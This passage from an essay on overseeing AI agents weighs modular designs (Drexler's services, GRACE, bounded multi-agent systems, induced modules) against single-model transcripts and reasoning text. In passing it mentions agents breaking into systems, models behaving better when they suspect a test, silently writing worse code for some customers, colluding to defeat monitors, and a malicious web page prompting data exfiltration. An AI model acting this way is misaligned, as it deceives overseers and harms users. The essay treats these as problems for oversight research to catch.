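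The article sets more specific requirements for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. These details would help an investigator reconstruct a wrongful identification, but they don't show why the system matched one face with another.

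Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. The six-month minimum may be too short. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have lost the evidence of the January incident before discovering the incident in August.

Article 73 of the Act requires a supplier to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The supplier must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction matters for replay, which needs the original system. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI system's role and the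 main elements of the decision.

Under the Act as originally adopted, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Whether the law required a particular log in late 2026 therefore depends on that amendment.

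Article 12 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a recorder for events such as the system being switched on, a request for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. A recorder that kept only those events would not have captured most of what investigators learned in Tempe, including every change in how the software classified the woman.

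## Whether single models are harder to oversee

Anthropic's transcripts came from single models, and the company identified the first three break-ins within a day of starting to look. Supporters of modular agents therefore have to show that separate parts give overseers something an ordinary transcript doesn't.

### Drexler's case for separate roles

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, including some that develop new services. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services and contrasts it with a single agent that plans, acts and improves itself.

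The argument doesn't require anyone to understand the components. Drexler expects neural networks to stay opaque, and suggests controlling and monitoring what passes between them. A component can't pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. Overseers can also watch which services a system uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

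This is a good use for an arbitration log, but it works only if the toxin service is separate. If one general model handles both recipes and chemistry, the log will contain two calls to the same model, and the overseer will have to read the requests.

Developers can also test a component of a modular agent by itself, outside any agent that has goals and perhaps a reason to deceive them. They can compare rival designs, or use one system to look for faults in another's work.

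In a 2023 post, Drexler applied similar ideas to language models under the name "open agency". The post has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and divides the work into roles:

| Role | What an overseer could inspect |
|---|---|
| proposing plans | every plan, including the rejected ones |
| judging plans | each critic's objections and comparisons |
| acting | each step, with its cost and deadline |
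| monitoring | differences between the plan and the results |

For narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as board games and driving, Drexler thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic. (After the Tempe crash, though, the records of separate driving components were very useful to investigators.)

Plans in an open agency have to be explicit because other components must act on them, and Drexler suggests rejecting any that are poorly explained. An overseer can then read what the planner recommends, but will find it harder to notice a good plan that the planner never proposed, since the log would not include it.

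Judges also have less influence than readers may infer from the table. Choosing one of eight plans supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a ten-page plan contains many thousands. Judges can contribute more by asking for revisions, but most of the content still comes from the planner.

### Soares's objection and Drexler's answer

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected to the services model in July 2022. He addressed an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that it might misrepresent the real one. He argued that either the separate services lack "the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem.

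This view rests on a prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point start to generalise rapidly to new domains, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. If that happened to a planner, its log entries could look the same as before, but its critics would be judging plans from a far more capable system than the one developers had tested. Soares also expects that somebody else would build an undivided system that would outpace people working with narrow services.

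Drexler answers the first half by saying that the parts don't have to be weak. The open agency post describes roles and relationships, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and a very capable model could fill any role.

That leaves the possibility that a capable part is dangerous. Here Drexler relies on the other parts to expose it, which works only if they don't collude. The 2019 report lists conditions that make collusion harder:

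- There are many actors.
- Collusion fails unless everyone takes part.
- The actors have different histories and opposing objectives.
- Each decision is made once, and most actions are hidden from the other actors.
- The actors don't share knowledge of their circumstances.

The Hugging Face break-in is relevant, although the OpenAI agents involved were taking a test, not checking one another's work. There were enough agents to satisfy the condition about numbers, but they were working on the same test and sharing what they learned. The attack went ahead even though many took no part, so large numbers are evidently not enough. An agent whose planner and critics are copies of one model would also lack much of the diversity that Drexler's argument needs.

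Drexler accepts that services would reduce but not solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, and that interacting services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Soares's objection is strongest against relying on separate parts to make very powerful AI safe. It has much less force against using the parts' logs to investigate today's agents, for example to find out why one booked the wrong flight.

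### Two proposals from 2026

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, separate what an agent may do from how it pursues its goals. They object to the usual design, in which one policy settles both questions and nobody can inspect or dispute the ethical part by itself. GRACE, their alternative, works in three stages:

permitted kinds of action = moral module(observation)

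proposed action = decision module(permitted kinds, observation)

final action = guard(proposed action, permitted kinds, observation)

The moral module applies explicit rules, some of which take priority over others. The decision module can be almost any AI agent, and the guard blocks proposals that don't fit a permitted kind of action. A human adviser or a committee can correct the agent by saying what it should have done and why.

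Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module has a rule about protecting private data, which covers the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that the therapist should have reported the risk. The moral module then gains a rule about reporting foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy. Anyone can read the correction, and the decision module does not change.

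A log would be less informative in a harder case, where the patient also asks the agent not to intervene. Another rule favours following patients' explicit wishes, and nobody has ranked it against the rule about reporting harm, so the moral module permits either action. A log would show why both options were open, but the decision module, which nobody can read, would choose between calling for help and staying silent. If the agent decides to call, the guard can check that it is calling an emergency number.

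Researchers have built proof-of-concept versions of GRACE for reinforcement learning and language models. Jahn and colleagues still plan to measure how much the design reduces performance and how well it learns from real human overseers.

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues for limiting what each part can do as well as what it is for. For example, no single agent in a company's assistant should have all three of access to private data, access to untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, because instructions on a malicious page could make it send the data out. If different agents hold these permissions, the data has to pass between them, and software can log or block that transfer.

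Hyland and colleagues limit the parts' abilities, so they have to explain how the parts will do difficult work, which is one half of Soares's dilemma. Drexler faces the other half, because he allows very capable parts and has to explain what keeps them in check. Hyland and colleagues concede that open-ended research and complex planning may be hard to divide, and that some useful abilities are also dangerous.

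They also warn that if the arbiter must be a highly capable orchestrator with access to everything, the design recreates the single model at a higher level. They suggest using orchestrators with narrow mandates that check one another. They acknowledge that even then, a group of simple agents may behave less predictably than one model. They argue that people could still govern such a group if its agents communicate through readable channels, but they don't test this.

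### Finding modules inside one network

A network may also develop functional parts without a designer assigning them. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encouraged such parts to form in small agents that moved around grids. In one task the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In two others, one of them three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles.

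The researchers gave every neuron a position on an imaginary map and penalised long connections:

penalty = λ Σ log(1 + (d − d₀) |w|), summed over all connections

Here |w| is the strength of a connection and d is the distance between its two neurons. The setting d₀ adjusts how much distance matters, and λ scales the whole penalty. With d − d₀ = 1, a connection of strength 1 adds a penalty of 0.69. Doubling d − d₀ raises this to 1.10. Two connections of strength 1 add a larger penalty than one of strength 2 (1.39 against 1.10), so the penalty also encourages a few strong connections over many weak ones. During training, a program sometimes swapped neurons' positions to lower the total penalty.

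Another program then looked for modules by grouping strongly connected neurons and merging neighbouring groups until a score stopped improving. The score was higher for groups that had few outside connections and groups that matched which neurons were active together. The modules it found controlled movement in different directions.

To check these roles, Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50, then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes:

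| Task | Disabled module | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | forward/backward | 83% fewer of these moves |
| keys, large penalty | up/down | 95% fewer |
| keys, small penalty | up/down | 91% fewer |
| keys, small penalty | left/right | 42% fewer |

Part of this effect may be built into the test. If a module includes the connections to the "left" and "right" outputs, making those connections strongly negative will probably suppress those moves whatever the rest of the module does. The other moves are better evidence. In the obstacle tasks, the agents succeeded less often, but the share of their actions that failed did not rise. An animation on the project page for *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* shows an agent that can no longer move left or right but still dodges obstacles by moving up and down.

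Reversing the signs of a module's parameters did more damage than disabling it. In the key task with the large penalty, up and down moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled, and to 1 success for every 103 failures with its signs reversed. An overseer could therefore test a part of this single network much as they would test a separately built module.

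The method also exposed a fault in an agent that played Pong. Its network relied heavily on the opponent's position, which was a useful clue because the opponent always followed the ball. The agent would have been vulnerable to an opponent that played differently. This is the same kind of mistake as responding to a red wall instead of lava. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent, which then played only slightly worse.

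These results weaken the claim that overseers need a designed arbiter. But the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the modules correspond to directions, not objectives. The left/right module steers the agent both towards the goal and away from obstacles. Someone who wants to know whether the goal or an obstacle made the agent go left would still have to move one of them and see what changes.

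### Reasoning text as a rival to the log

For large language models, the main alternative to an arbitration log is the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The biggest advantage of this text is that it can contain considerations no designer anticipated, whereas a log can list only the modules that exist. For example, nobody would have built a module for Claude Mythos 5's idea that the real system it broke into was staged.

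Reasoning text also comes with the model, so an overseer doesn't have to redesign the agent to get it. On difficult problems, a model may need to write this text to reach its answer. In Khanzadeh's experiment, altering the reasoning changed answers far more often on math problems than on factual questions.

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and divides oversight into three jobs: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Reasoning text can help with all three if it reflects how the model will behave.

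Taylor and colleagues warn that AI systems may become harder to oversee in all three ways. Tests before release are a weak point because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. If its reasoning text shows this suspicion, overseers at least know to treat the result with caution. Separating the model's roles wouldn't remove the problem, since a planner or critic could suspect a test too.

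Reasoning text can also leave things out. If a model writes worse code for one customer than for others and doesn't mention this in its reasoning, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would probably miss the difference.

An arbitration log might miss it as well. Entries showing that the orchestrator called the coding worker and that the worker returned a program would look normal even if the worker had quietly given up on a better solution. Overseers could look for this by setting matched tasks that differ only in the customer's name. They can run that test on any agent, with or without modules.

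A modular design could still help by limiting the information each part receives. If the coding worker isn't given the customer's name, the name can't affect its work, although the code may reveal who the customer is. Hiding the purpose of a task as well would raise an ethical problem, because a worker that isn't told what its code is for can't object to it.

A single model can be monitored over whole runs as well as step by step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused internal access, then restored limited access after adding whole-run monitoring and other measures. Monitoring whole runs can detect harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps, which rules applied to single tool calls can miss.

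### What separation costs

Making an agent's parts readable can lower its performance. In the experiments by Soligo and colleagues, average returns were 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the two obstacle tasks by the time modules appeared, but only 0.8% lower in the key task. Training took 17% longer on average, though the networks ended up with at most about a tenth as many parameters, so they would take less compute to run. The modular agents that Dulberg and colleagues tested did as well as single ones or better, so the loss in performance isn't inevitable.

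For language-model agents, the effect of splitting work among several agents depends on the task. Hyland and colleagues expect several agents to be most useful when work can proceed in parallel or divides naturally into roles. A single agent may do better when each step builds on the last or requires seeing everything at once. Hand-offs also take time and computing power, which can cancel out any savings from using smaller specialists.

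Developers can recover some of the lost performance by training the parts together, but this weakens the separation that made the log readable, as in the semantic drift that Jacob and colleagues found. A developer who keeps tuning an agent this way has to keep retesting what its log entries mean.

Developers also face pressure to merge the parts entirely, as Tesla did in its end-to-end driving software. Even Drexler expects specialised modules to overlap, because a module that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from what other modules learned from mathematics. In the 2019 report, he suggests that developers would divide up expertise to improve performance rather than to restrict what each part can do. An overseer who wants strict boundaries may therefore need a rule or a customer requirement to preserve them.

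Drexler is more confident that roles will stay separate. He argues in the 2023 post that merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and simplify nothing. This seems plausible for auditing, which is valuable largely because it is independent. The argument is less clear for planning and acting, since a model that does both never has to pass its plan to another component in a form that component can understand.

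### Comparing agents of equal ability

None of the studies cited so far compares modular and single agents of equal ability on an oversight task. The user study in *xSRL* came closest, but its agents differed in how safely they behaved. Dulberg and colleagues matched their networks in size but measured performance, not oversight. Hyland and colleagues leave for future research the question of when modular systems are preferable.

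To compare the two kinds of agent fairly, researchers would first train both to the same score, then plant the same faults in each, such as a failure to recognise lava beside a blue wall. Overseers would get equal time with each agent and the best record it can provide. The modular agent's record would be a log of every module's proposal and the arbiter's scores, while the single model's could be reasoning text or a map of induced modules. The researchers would count the faults overseers found and measure how well they predicted each agent's behaviour in new situations.

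Many tool-using agents produce both an arbitration log and reasoning text, so the experiment should also include one such agent and withhold each record in turn. Researchers would need to report how much extra training the modular agent took to reach the same score, because matching the scores would otherwise hide the design's main drawback.
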